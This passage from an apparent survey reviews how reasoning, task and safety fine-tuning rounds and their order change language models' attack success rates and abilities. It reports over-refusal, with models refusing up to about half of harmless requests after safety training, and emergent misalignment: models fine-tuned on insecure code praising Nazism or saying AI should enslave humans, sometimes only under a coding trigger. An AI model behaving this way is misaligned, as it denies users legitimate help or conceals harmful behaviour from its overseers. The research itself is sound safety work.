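More recent studies mostly concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers can produce one by SFT on worked solutions to hard problems, typically in math. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) compared three such models with Qwen-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model they all started from. On 1,000 harmful prompts, ASR was 16.7% for the original model, 29.5% for LIMO, 50.7% for a model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning data, and 60.4% for s1.1. The models with the largest gains on GPQA also had the largest rises in ASR, but the comparison covers only three models, each trained on different data, so it can't show that this pattern holds in general.

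The 7B version of s1.1 lost most of its refusals of openly harmful requests during reasoning training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of harmful prompts. On two sets of mostly plain requests, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3% to 72% and from 5% to 62%. On WildJailbreak, where the prompts disguise their purpose and had often worked on the starting model, it rose only from 43% to 51%.

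A possible objection is that the weights haven't lost anything, and that a model which thinks at length simply has more opportunities to talk itself into an answer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran a neat test of this. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so the researchers could compare the two modes on identical weights:

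| Qwen3 size | ASR without thinking | ASR with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking raised the ASR by at most 9 points, and the difference at 8B could be chance. The ASR of s1.1 rose by more than 40 points after its reasoning round. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the rise in s1.1 came from training.

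Latif and colleagues also followed OLMo 3, an open 7B model whose developers released the weights from each training stage. One branch of the training produces an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the other a reasoning model (Think). After supervised fine-tuning, both went through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The table gives attack success rates on two benchmarks of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench first and AILuminate second.

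| Stage | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0%, 35.4% | 39.0%, 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0%, 4.8% | 8.9%, 13.8% |
| After all stages | 3.9%, 9.8% | 7.6%, 15.3% |

The reasoning branch ended less safe than the Instruct branch but far safer than the base model. The later stages reduced its safety only slightly, while the Instruct branch's attack success rate on AILuminate doubled. The branches used different data and objectives, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning itself.

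A third group of OLMo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on a single kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, the attack success rate was 25.7% after training on code and 35.1% after training on math, both below the base model's 39.0%. Math training raised the rate slightly on AILuminate. The two decreases don't fit the paper's summary that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate in all cases. Overall, the results are consistent with the idea that the large safety losses elsewhere came from weakening refusals taught by earlier training, since a base model has few of these to lose.

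### A coding round with effects outside code

Task training can also alter a model in a way that the ASR does not measure. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, in an experiment they first reported in 2025 and describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). The prompts were ordinary requests for help, and the responses were code with an undisclosed security vulnerability. After this round, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks, as expected.

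The fine-tuned GPT-4o also behaved differently outside coding. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions on unrelated subjects, such as what to do about boredom, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended illegal or dangerous acts, praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time, while weaker models almost never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

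They used several controls to find out what caused it:

- A round on secure code did not have a similar effect, so training on code was not enough.
- Neither did a round on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The vulnerabilities themselves were therefore not enough either.
- A round that trained the model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but without the broad misalignment.

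One hypothesis is that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the responses it is trained on. Code that secretly endangers the person who asked for help looks malicious, so training on it could lead to harmful behaviour outside coding. The models trained on insecure code still typically refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who checked only the attack success rate (ASR) could wrongly conclude that the coding round had done no harm.

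*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that emergent misalignment is entangled with catastrophic forgetting, since the model starts with safety training and then trains on very different data. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no safety training to forget. That model answered every question with code, so they embedded their questions in the source code of a small web application. With this setup, fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers at a high rate, and fine-tuning on secure code did not.

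Asking GPT-4o to answer in the form of Python code raised its rate of misaligned answers, and some models that had seemed fine when asked plain questions gave misaligned answers in this format. A low rate on ordinary prompts is therefore only moderate evidence that a coding round was harmless.

### How easily training reverses the effect

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that light fine-tuning easily mitigates emergent misalignment, though it limits the claim to this kind of misalignment. It is less clear how much fine-tuning is needed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA in three alternating rounds.

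Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky advice, which made it broadly misaligned. Training on 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the rate of misalignment, and a second round on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. The result with 40 examples is therefore weak evidence of how much data a repair needs, and they have not shown that the same number would work after training on insecure code.

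Harmless data can also hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, harmless behaviour. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions. They gave misaligned answers when a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) about coding was added, and did so more often when the training mixture contained a larger share of insecure code. The harmless data was mixed with the insecure code, not added in a later round to repair the model, but tests of such a repair should presumably include coding prompts.

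Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping the coding round early would prevent the misalignment. They tested a Qwen coding model every ten training steps and found that its coding behaviour began to shift before step 40, while its answers to general questions diverged from those of a control model only after about that point. Both trends then continued, so stopping early would also have cut short the task learning. For code, however, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports aligned checkpoints with acceptable task performance halfway through training. When the training data was bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from task learning.

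In both findings on code, the model starts learning the task before it becomes broadly misaligned. They differ on how much task performance a developer must give up to prevent this. At least some of the damage from training on code looks avoidable. A developer who knows that the code is insecure should remove it from the training data.

### Safety training makes a model forget more than unsafe behaviour

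If task training has made a model less safe, the obvious fix is more safety training. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, measured how this affects other things the model has recently learned. They trained LLaMA-7B on safety data, then on a mix that included unsafe examples, safe examples, general instructions and reading questions, and then on safety data again.

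| Unsafe content in the mixed round | Safety score, before and after the final round | Reading score, before and after the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answers | 0.57, 0.01 | 82.4, 75.7 |
| Toxic text | 0.45, 0.05 | 76.6, 68.1 |

A lower safety score is better here. The final round removed nearly all the measured bias and toxicity, but it also lowered the reading score. The model lost about 18% of its gain over the 45.7 it had scored in reading before the mixed round in the first case, and 28% in the second.

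Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting by how far the match between the model's outputs and the answers from the mixed round declined during the safety round. The match declined much more for unsafe examples than for the reading and instruction data. They suspect that this is because the safe examples contradict the unsafe ones, whereas the other data are mostly unrelated to both. One result supports this. When the safety round dealt with a different kind of harm from the unsafe examples, the model forgot unsafe and task examples at about the same pace. Models therefore forget unsafe examples more readily only when the safety data cover the same kind of harm, and the smallest model in the study, with 334 million parameters, did not do so even then.

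The model retained unsafe material that it appeared to have forgotten. In a longer experiment that alternated mixed and safety rounds, the bias returned as soon as the model was trained on the unsafe data again, and it grew over repeated cycles.

Zhao and colleagues used this selective forgetting to filter the training data. They trained the model once on the mixed data and then briefly on safety data, discarded the examples it had forgotten most, and retrained the original model on the rest. With biased data, this gave a safety score of 0.08 and a reading score of 83.1, so the reading loss was avoidable. But the method requires the earlier weights and data, and suitable safe examples.

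### The safety tax

Safety training reduced task performance much more in the reasoning models of Huang and colleagues. They started with a finished reasoning model and ran five passes of full fine-tuning over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, contains long chains of thought about the request. AIME24 has 30 competition math problems, and MATH500 has 500.

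| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training raised the average of the three reasoning scores by 23 points and the attack success rate (ASR) by 44. DirectRefusal then nearly eliminated harmful compliance but left the model below its starting point on all three reasoning tests. SafeChain lowered the reasoning average by only 7 points but left the ASR almost twice as high as before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability the safety tax and regard it as a trade-off that seems unavoidable when one kind of training follows the other.

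In the other two models, the trade-off between safety and reasoning is less regular than the word "tax" implies. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points in both and left ASRs of 6.3% for the DeepSeek model and 1.2% for LIMO. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by just one point, or two questions, and reduced its ASR from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points with SafeChain, but its ASR did not improve, going from 29.5% to 30.5%. If a model can lose points without becoming safer, the loss must depend on the particular data and training method, and another combination might avoid it.

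### Smaller changes to the weights

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data but changed the training method. They suspected that full fine-tuning altered the weights in many directions when refusal needs only a few. In a 14B model, the change to most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. So they tried rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, on three reasoning models with 7B to 14B parameters.

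LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and it kept their math, science and coding scores close to the original. A few scores fell slightly, such as coding at 14B, while the 7B model improved. So DirectRefusal doesn't have to destroy reasoning ability, despite the results in the last table.

A simplified mathematical model gives a reason. It replaces the network with a linear map that has already learned a base task (reasoning) and must now learn a second one (safety). If the LoRA rank is large enough for the second task, the loss on the base task satisfies

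$$L_{\text{base}} \le C\,\frac{\Delta}{d_{\text{base}}} + \text{a small term}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the amount by which the chosen rank exceeds the rank that the safety task needs, $d_{\text{base}}$ measures how many directions the base task is spread over, and $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If the safety task needs rank 1 and the developer picks rank 4, then $\Delta = 3$. With $d_{\text{base}} = 118.5$, the loss on the base task rises by at most about 2.5% of $C$. With $d_{\text{base}} = 15.5$ the limit is 19%, and with $d_{\text{base}} = 1.2$ it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Full fine-tuning in the same setting makes the model forget the base task entirely.

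The derivation assumes that the two tasks depend on separate directions in the input, which favours finding little interference between them. It predicts that LoRA should work less well when the ability being preserved is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a pattern consistent with this in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, where LoRA no longer gave a good balance of safety and usefulness. But they did not measure how many directions reasoning or instruction following occupies, and the result could instead be due to the model's size, since it was much smaller than the others.

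Xie and colleagues trained the 7B s1.1 model on the same data with a memory-saving form of LoRA, and the attack success rates on all three harmful prompt sets did not change. The model's reasoning was intact, but only because the training had hardly changed the model. LoRA can avoid the tax, but a high reasoning score after LoRA counts as a success only if the model has also become safer.

### Safety data in the model's own words

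Xie and colleagues attribute the tax from safety training to the data. Safety datasets usually contain reasoning and answers from another model or from people, and training on them pulls the model away from its own way of writing. Their remedy, published in February 2026, is to have the model rephrase the dataset before training on it. The model receives the original chain of thought in one prompt and the original answer in another, and restates each in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the instructions, a filter rejects it and the original text is used instead. Most of the resulting data is therefore on-model, meaning it was written by the model being trained.

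One study used full fine-tuning to compare the original and rewritten versions of three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Before this training, the 7B model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 61.7%.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | ASR, original data | ASR, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
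| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Rewriting the safety data prevented about three quarters of the loss in reasoning performance with DirectRefusal but only a fifth with STAR-1. The result was similar for a 32B model, whose reasoning average fell from 68.4% before safety training to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and 60.1% with the rewritten data. Its attack success rate was somewhat higher with the rewritten data, at 6.1% compared with 3.0%.

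Another experiment supports this explanation. With 600 training examples in every run, raising the share of rewritten ones from none to all increased reasoning accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The model's answers to math problems also stayed closer to those it gave before safety training. Rewriting could also change other things, such as the length or variety of the responses, so a style mismatch may not be the only cause.

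Some of the measured loss may come from answers the grader could not recognise rather than from weaker reasoning. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and random guessing would score about 10%. To score that far below chance, the model must often have failed to give a recognisable answer, possibly because the evaluation stopped each response at 5,000 tokens. Users would still get worse answers, but these averages probably exaggerate how much ability the model lost.

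The best result came from combining the two remedies, rewritten data and LoRA. The 7B model reached an average ASR of 1.3% and a reasoning average of 59.2%, slightly above its starting score. It is odd that the same LoRA settings had no effect on safety with the original data but a large effect with the rewritten data, and a replication would help. If the result holds up, safety training did not reduce this model's reasoning ability.

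### Rewards that protect reasoning

Reinforcement learning is another way to keep training close to the model's own behaviour, because it uses responses sampled from the model as it trains (on-policy data). *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a short SFT round on 100 prompts and then trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. On safety tasks, another language model checks whether the chain of thought assesses the request, whether the response contains anything harmful, whether the thought and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. On math and code tasks, the reward depends on whether the result is correct or the program works.

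When the safety update would harm reasoning, the method corrects it. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ for that of the reasoning loss. The corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

If the inner product is positive or zero, the formula leaves $g_s$ unchanged. If it is negative, the formula removes the part of $g_s$ that opposes $g_r$, so a small step for safety no longer raises the reasoning loss. Larger steps can still raise it, and the formula protects only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato built their method on the same sign test.

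On a 7B reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over math, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. At 1.5B and 14B, the average over those tests rose slightly. The 7B average again hides a larger drop on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the gradient correction, the LiveCodeBench score was a further 1.2 points lower and the MATH500 score was 2.5 points lower, so the correction seems to help a little.

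SFT on STAR-1 lowered the 7B model's general average by 4 points, and reinforcement learning with a single safety reward had about the same effect. Xie and colleagues had measured a 17-point loss after training s1.1 on STAR-1. The two studies used different tests, but they also started from different models, and a model's earlier reasoning training may affect how much general ability it loses when trained on the same safety data.

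Latif and colleagues restored some safety with far less data, training VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Their method tries random changes to the weights, favours those that earn higher rewards and pulls the model back towards its starting weights. The attack success rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the level of the Qwen model that VibeThinker came from, and math accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the attack success rate fell only to 13.8%. The result is promising but not settled, because the researchers trained each version once and had already used the test prompts in earlier trials.

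### Refusals of harmless requests

Most of the reasoning loss in *Safety Tax* therefore looks avoidable. The remedies are much less successful at stopping a model from refusing too often. Xie and colleagues tested the 7B s1.1 model on harmless requests that look dangerous. It refused none of them before safety training. Afterwards it refused 50% with DirectRefusal, 51% with STAR-1 and 19% with R1-ACT, which trains the model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer.

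Training on just ten examples reduced the attack success rate from 61.7% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the dataset. This suggests the model still had some ability to refuse, which took little training to restore. But the ten examples from R1-ACT were all harmful, and the model apparently didn't learn from them when to refuse. Its over-refusal rate was 56%, compared with 19% after training on the full dataset.

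Sun and colleagues found the same in a reasoning model, which refused 5% of harmless requests before their method was applied and 48% afterwards. The safety scores of this version match those in their main results, so the model that kept its reasoning ability probably also refused almost half of these requests. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with a reward for answering them, reduced refusals of harmless requests to 22% and raised the average attack success rate from 1% to 4%. This was a much better balance, but the model still refused harmless requests more than four times as often as it had originally.

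## How much the order of rounds matters

A developer who plans several rounds has to decide whether safety training comes before or after task training, and how to order the task rounds. The order of the task rounds also affects safety, because they often start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, and some sequences weaken that behaviour more than others.

### Safety training first or last

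Ung and colleagues compared the two orders directly. They started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training of its own, and paired each of three task datasets with each of three safety datasets:

- ARC has grade-school science questions with four options.
- CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five options.
- CommonsenseQA 2.0 has statements to which the model answers yes or no.
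- ToxiGen has statements about 13 demographic groups, which the model labels as toxic or not toxic.
- BBQ has questions that invite stereotyped answers. Each has three options, one of which is that the question can't be answered.
- SaFeRDialogues has conversations in which someone objects to an unsafe remark. The model writes a reply, and a classifier judges whether it is safe.

Ung and colleagues report cutting every dataset to 2,261 examples, although an appendix lists 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues. Each round lasted 100 updates, and the scores are averages of three runs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on the first round's task after the second round.

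| Pair | Task accuracy lost, safety second | Safety accuracy lost, task second |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, ToxiGen | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC, BBQ | 1.0 | 43.5 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA, ToxiGen | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA, BBQ | 16.9 | 46.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, SaFeRDialogues | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, ToxiGen | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, BBQ | 7.4 | 13.5 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0, SaFeRDialogues | −1.0 | 4.4 |

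The safety loss is larger than the loss on the other task in all nine pairs, averaging 17.9 points against 3.8. Ung and colleagues link the difference to how sharply the loss function curves around the weights reached in the first round. The losses vary a lot between pairs, though. Training on BBQ after ARC lowered the ARC score by one point, while training on BBQ after CommonsenseQA lowered the CommonsenseQA score by 17 points.

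The three pairs with CommonsenseQA 2.0 are also less clear than they look. After its own round, the model scored only 61.1% on these yes-or-no questions, so its accuracy could fall only about 11 points before reaching the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A ToxiGen round removed 84% of the model's above-chance accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0, and the reverse order removed 92% of its above-chance accuracy on ToxiGen. The asymmetry reverses with BBQ. The model lost 67% of its above-chance accuracy on CommonsenseQA 2.0 when BBQ came second, but only 21% on BBQ when CommonsenseQA 2.0 came second. The evidence that safety is more fragile therefore comes mainly from ARC and CommonsenseQA.

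### Colliding answer formats

Five of the six datasets require a short answer in a fixed format, and two rounds can interfere simply because they train different habits for the same format. BBQ, ARC and CommonsenseQA all train the model to end with "The best answer is" and a letter. ToxiGen and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both require one of two verdicts on a short text. The three largest safety losses, 38 to 47 points, all came from pairs of datasets with the same format. When the formats differed, the losses were 1 to 14 points.

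BBQ is probably the clearest case. Half of its training questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and the right choice is then the option that says the answer can't be determined. Questions in ARC and CommonsenseQA can always be answered, so a round on either could teach the model to stop choosing that option. If the test has the same split, a model that got every clear question right and every ambiguous one wrong would score 50%. The model scored 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA, and Ung and colleagues found that it was much worse on the ambiguous questions.

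That is still a loss, since a model that guesses in such cases often guesses the stereotype. But it is very different from complying with a request for help with a crime, which none of the six datasets tests. SaFeRDialogues, the only one with free-form replies, is the closest to ordinary safety training, and the model lost at most 4.4 points on it. Format doesn't explain everything either, because ARC has the same format as BBQ, and the model kept almost all of its ARC score after a round of BBQ.

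The experiment is decent evidence that the order matters, but weak evidence about how much refusal behaviour a task round removes. It also doesn't show that safety training generally does little harm to earlier abilities when it comes last. The reasoning model s1.1 lost 23 points on GPQA when Huang and colleagues trained it to refuse after its reasoning round.

Order can matter even between two rounds that both teach refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned to decline harmful requests in one round and questions beyond their knowledge in another. When the safety round came first, the model refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of its general ability and gave fewer correct answers. The model learned both kinds of refusal and kept its abilities when the knowledge round came first.

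### Some groups lose more protection than others

ToxiGen and BBQ label their examples by demographic group, so Ung and colleagues could check whether a task round worsened the model's judgements equally across groups. Their measure, biased forgetting, is the loss for one group minus the average loss.

Fine-tuning on any of the three task datasets after a ToxiGen round reduced the model's accuracy most on statements about Muslims. Accuracy on these fell by about 48 points after CommonsenseQA 2.0, compared with an average loss of 38. It fell by 14 points after ARC and 9 after CommonsenseQA, both about twice the average. Jewish people and Native Americans were also among the five worst-affected groups each time. On BBQ the gaps were smaller, at most 4.5 points, but age and disability were always among the four categories with the largest losses.

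With around 340 test statements per group in ToxiGen, gaps of 7 to 10 points are unlikely to be noise. It is less certain that they show something general about these groups. Ung and colleagues started every second round from the best first-round model, so the repeated pattern may partly reflect weak spots in that one model. An average safety score would not have shown these gaps.

### Three tasks in six orders

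Most developers who fine-tune a released model can choose the order of only their own rounds, because the original safety training is already done. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested how much that order matters in two models. Both had already been through safety training, but before any further training Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52.1% of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 5.8%.

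Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained each model with LoRA in three rounds of 5,000 examples each, one on Python code, one on summaries of German news articles, and one on multiple-choice science questions. The study mainly compares ways of replaying safety data, but it also includes runs on task data alone in all six orders. After every round, they sent the model 240 HarmBench requests, none about copyright, and a classifier judged the responses. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each round.

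| Order of rounds | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% |
| Science, German, code | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% |
| German, code, science | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% |
| Code, science, German | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% |
| German, science, code | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% |
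| Science, code, German | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% |

Every sequence made the model less safe. Mistral's attack success rate (ASR), which had been 52.1%, averaged 68.7% at the end of the six orders, and Llama's went up from 5.8% to an average of 33.5%. The sequences used the same 15,000 examples and differed only in order, but the final ASR ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama.

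These differences are too large to be random variation between runs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the first order with three random seeds, and the final ASR had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on Mistral and 2.5 on Llama.

Gemma-2-9B, a third model, was more robust. Its ASR rose from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six orders, ranging from 5.8% to 15.4%. The highest ASR came from training on code, then German, then science, so the worst order ended with science questions on all three models.

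### The same code round can raise or lower the ASR

The effect of the code round depended on what came before it. The next table shows the change in ASR, in points, that the code round caused in each position. Code came second in two of the orders and third in two others.

| Position of the code round | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| First | +7.1 | +24.6 |
| Second | −2.1, −2.9 | +1.7, +11.7 |
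| Third | −8.7, −15.0 | −2.5, −14.2 |

Fine-tuning on code made both models less safe when it came first and lowered the ASR in all four sequences where it came last, although the 2.5-point drop amounts to only six requests. One test after a single round would therefore be a poor guide to how code data affects safety.

Wherever the code round came in the order, the ASR just after it was between 58% and 67% on Mistral and between 20% and 30% on Llama. Training on code seems to move each model towards a certain level of compliance, so the ASR rises if the model was below that level and falls if it was above it.

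Runs on code alone fit this reasonably well. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three rounds, the ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral, to about 70%, and by 22.9 points on Llama, to about 29%. Llama's result is within the range for a code round in the mixed sequences, and Mistral's is slightly above it. So the later code rounds in the mixed sequences lowered the ASR by replacing some of the effect of the rounds before them, not because code is good for safety.

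A lower ASR after code might mean that the model had started to refuse again, or that its harmful answers had become less useful. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama's over-refusal rate fell from 72.4% before fine-tuning to an average of 12.3% over the six orders, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With so little variation, no order can have come close to restoring the model's original caution. The model could still have regained some refusals of harmful requests specifically, but someone would have to read the responses to find out.

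### Does the last round simply win?

Dong and colleagues found that a 7B model solved 48% of GSM8K problems when math came last and between 27% and 38% when it didn't. If the last round always outweighed the earlier ones in this way, a developer would only have to choose what comes last.

The final ASR in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's six orders partly fits this rule. On Mistral, it averaged 75% after sequences that ended with science, 68% after those that ended with German and 63% after those that ended with code. On Llama, the averages were 48%, 31% and 22% respectively. A second Mistral run with another seed gave the same ranking, but the gap between science and code shrank from 13 points to 8.

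Yet the rule that only the last round counts fails badly for the science round on Llama. The ASR was 10.4% after a science round that came first, and 43.3% or 52.1% after one that came last. The earlier rounds had evidently changed the model in a way that made the science round far more damaging.

Which round came last accounts for roughly 91% of the variance in final ASR on Llama but only 61% on Mistral. Sorting six results into three pairs at random would account for 40% on average. The position of the science round accounts for 84% on Llama and 88% on Mistral, with final ASR higher the later that round came. This pattern describes the results at least as well as "the last round wins", but it was found after the fact in only six results per model, so it shouldn't be used as a rule about science questions.

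The last round clearly matters a great deal, but later rounds can undo damage from the middle of a sequence as well as overwrite earlier training. In the plain fine-tuning runs of *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.1% on GSM8K after its math round and 55.3% after a round of medical questions. A round on reading comprehension then raised the score to 64.5%, although it contained no math training. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that also processes images, whose performance dropped after a round on counting objects and rebounded after one on identifying birds.

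### Math, medicine and code

An experiment from May 2026 suggests that medical knowledge depends less on order than math does. Han, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained LLaMA3-8B on math, medical questions and code in all six orders. They did not use plain fine-tuning. Their method first runs a short trial on each dataset to find the 5% of weights most relevant to it, and each round then changes only those weights. (An unrelated benchmark, also named TRACE, supplied the three tasks of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.)

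| Order of rounds | GSM8K | HumanEval | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, medical, code | 58.0% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Math, code, medical | 47.4% | 52.4% | 60.9% |
| Medical, math, code | 46.9% | 51.2% | 62.0% |
| Medical, code, math | 63.8% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Code, math, medical | 49.3% | 48.2% | 61.7% |
| Code, medical, math | 61.1% | 53.7% | 61.9% |

Math scores were again highest when the math round came last, averaging 62% against 50% in the other positions. Code scores were no higher when the code round came last. The medical score barely changed, and it was slightly higher in three orders where the medical round came first or second than in the two where it came last.

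The medical scores may be stable because the medical training had little effect on them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which used plain fine-tuning on three other models, a medical round raised accuracy on a similar exam by only 1 to 4 points, and a later round on reading comprehension lowered it by at most one point. The models presumably learned most of their medical knowledge in pretraining, which would make that knowledge harder to lose than a skill taught in a single round.

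Han and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to order, since the average of the three scores stays between 53% and 62%. But GSM8K varied by 17 points, which would matter to a developer who needs math. They also ran plain fine-tuning in only one order, so their results can't show how much of the order effect the method removes. The comparison in that one order also looks unreliable, because joint training reached only 23.3% on GSM8K, compared with 41.2% for plain sequential LoRA. Dong and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that the settings Han and colleagues used didn't suit joint training.

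Some of the variation is also hard to explain. The model scored 58.0% on GSM8K after training on math, then medicine, then code, but 46.9% after medicine, then math, then code, although math was more recent in the second sequence. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether the medical round helped preserve math performance or the first score was high by chance.

### Order checks on other safety-trained models

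Two studies from April 2026 tested order as a side question, and they point in opposite directions.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medical, legal and code data. The order of the three datasets hardly seemed to affect safety, which they scored as the average of a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias. Ordinary training in the order medical, legal, code lowered the score from 91.4 to 43.6, and across all six orders it ended between 40.5 and 44.9.

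However, the averaging may hide part of the effect. Refusals make up only a third of the score, so if the other two parts stayed the same, a 4.4-point range would correspond to about 13 points in the refusal rate. That would still be less than the variation on Llama-3, but not far below the 18 points on Mistral.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports much larger differences on LLaMA-3.1-8B. All the sequences began with a round of general instructions, and the harmful requests came from a collection called AdvBench. The paper omits ordinary training on the full data from this comparison, so the closest substitute is training on a random fifth of each dataset:

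| Rounds after general instructions | ASR, random fifth of the data | ASR, O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Math, medical, reading | 31.9% | 23.3% |
| Medical, math, reading | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Reading, medical, math | 15.5% | 4.0% |

O-LoRA is a form of LoRA that confines each task's changes to directions the earlier tasks did not use. The first two sequences differ only in whether math or medicine came first, and both end with reading comprehension, so the gap between them can't be due to which task came last.

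But the figures may not be comparable. Those for the main order average the attack success rate (ASR) after each of the four rounds over three runs, and the individual values varied widely. The figures for the other two orders have no measure of spread, and their ASR was lower than in the main order for every method tested. A difference in how the researchers averaged the results could explain this as easily as a real effect of order.

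The experiments of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado are the best evidence on how much order matters, because they report results on the same test for every round of every order. They make it likely that the order of task rounds can change a model's safety loss by tens of points, but they don't establish that it usually does. Gemma's range of about 10 points shows that the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

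Order also affects forgetting when models train on data other than instructions. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) reports training on web text, Wikipedia articles and GSM8K in all six orders. Forgetting in the standard models used for comparison varied substantially with the order, and was especially high when Wikipedia or GSM8K came early and web text came late.

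### Choosing an order in advance

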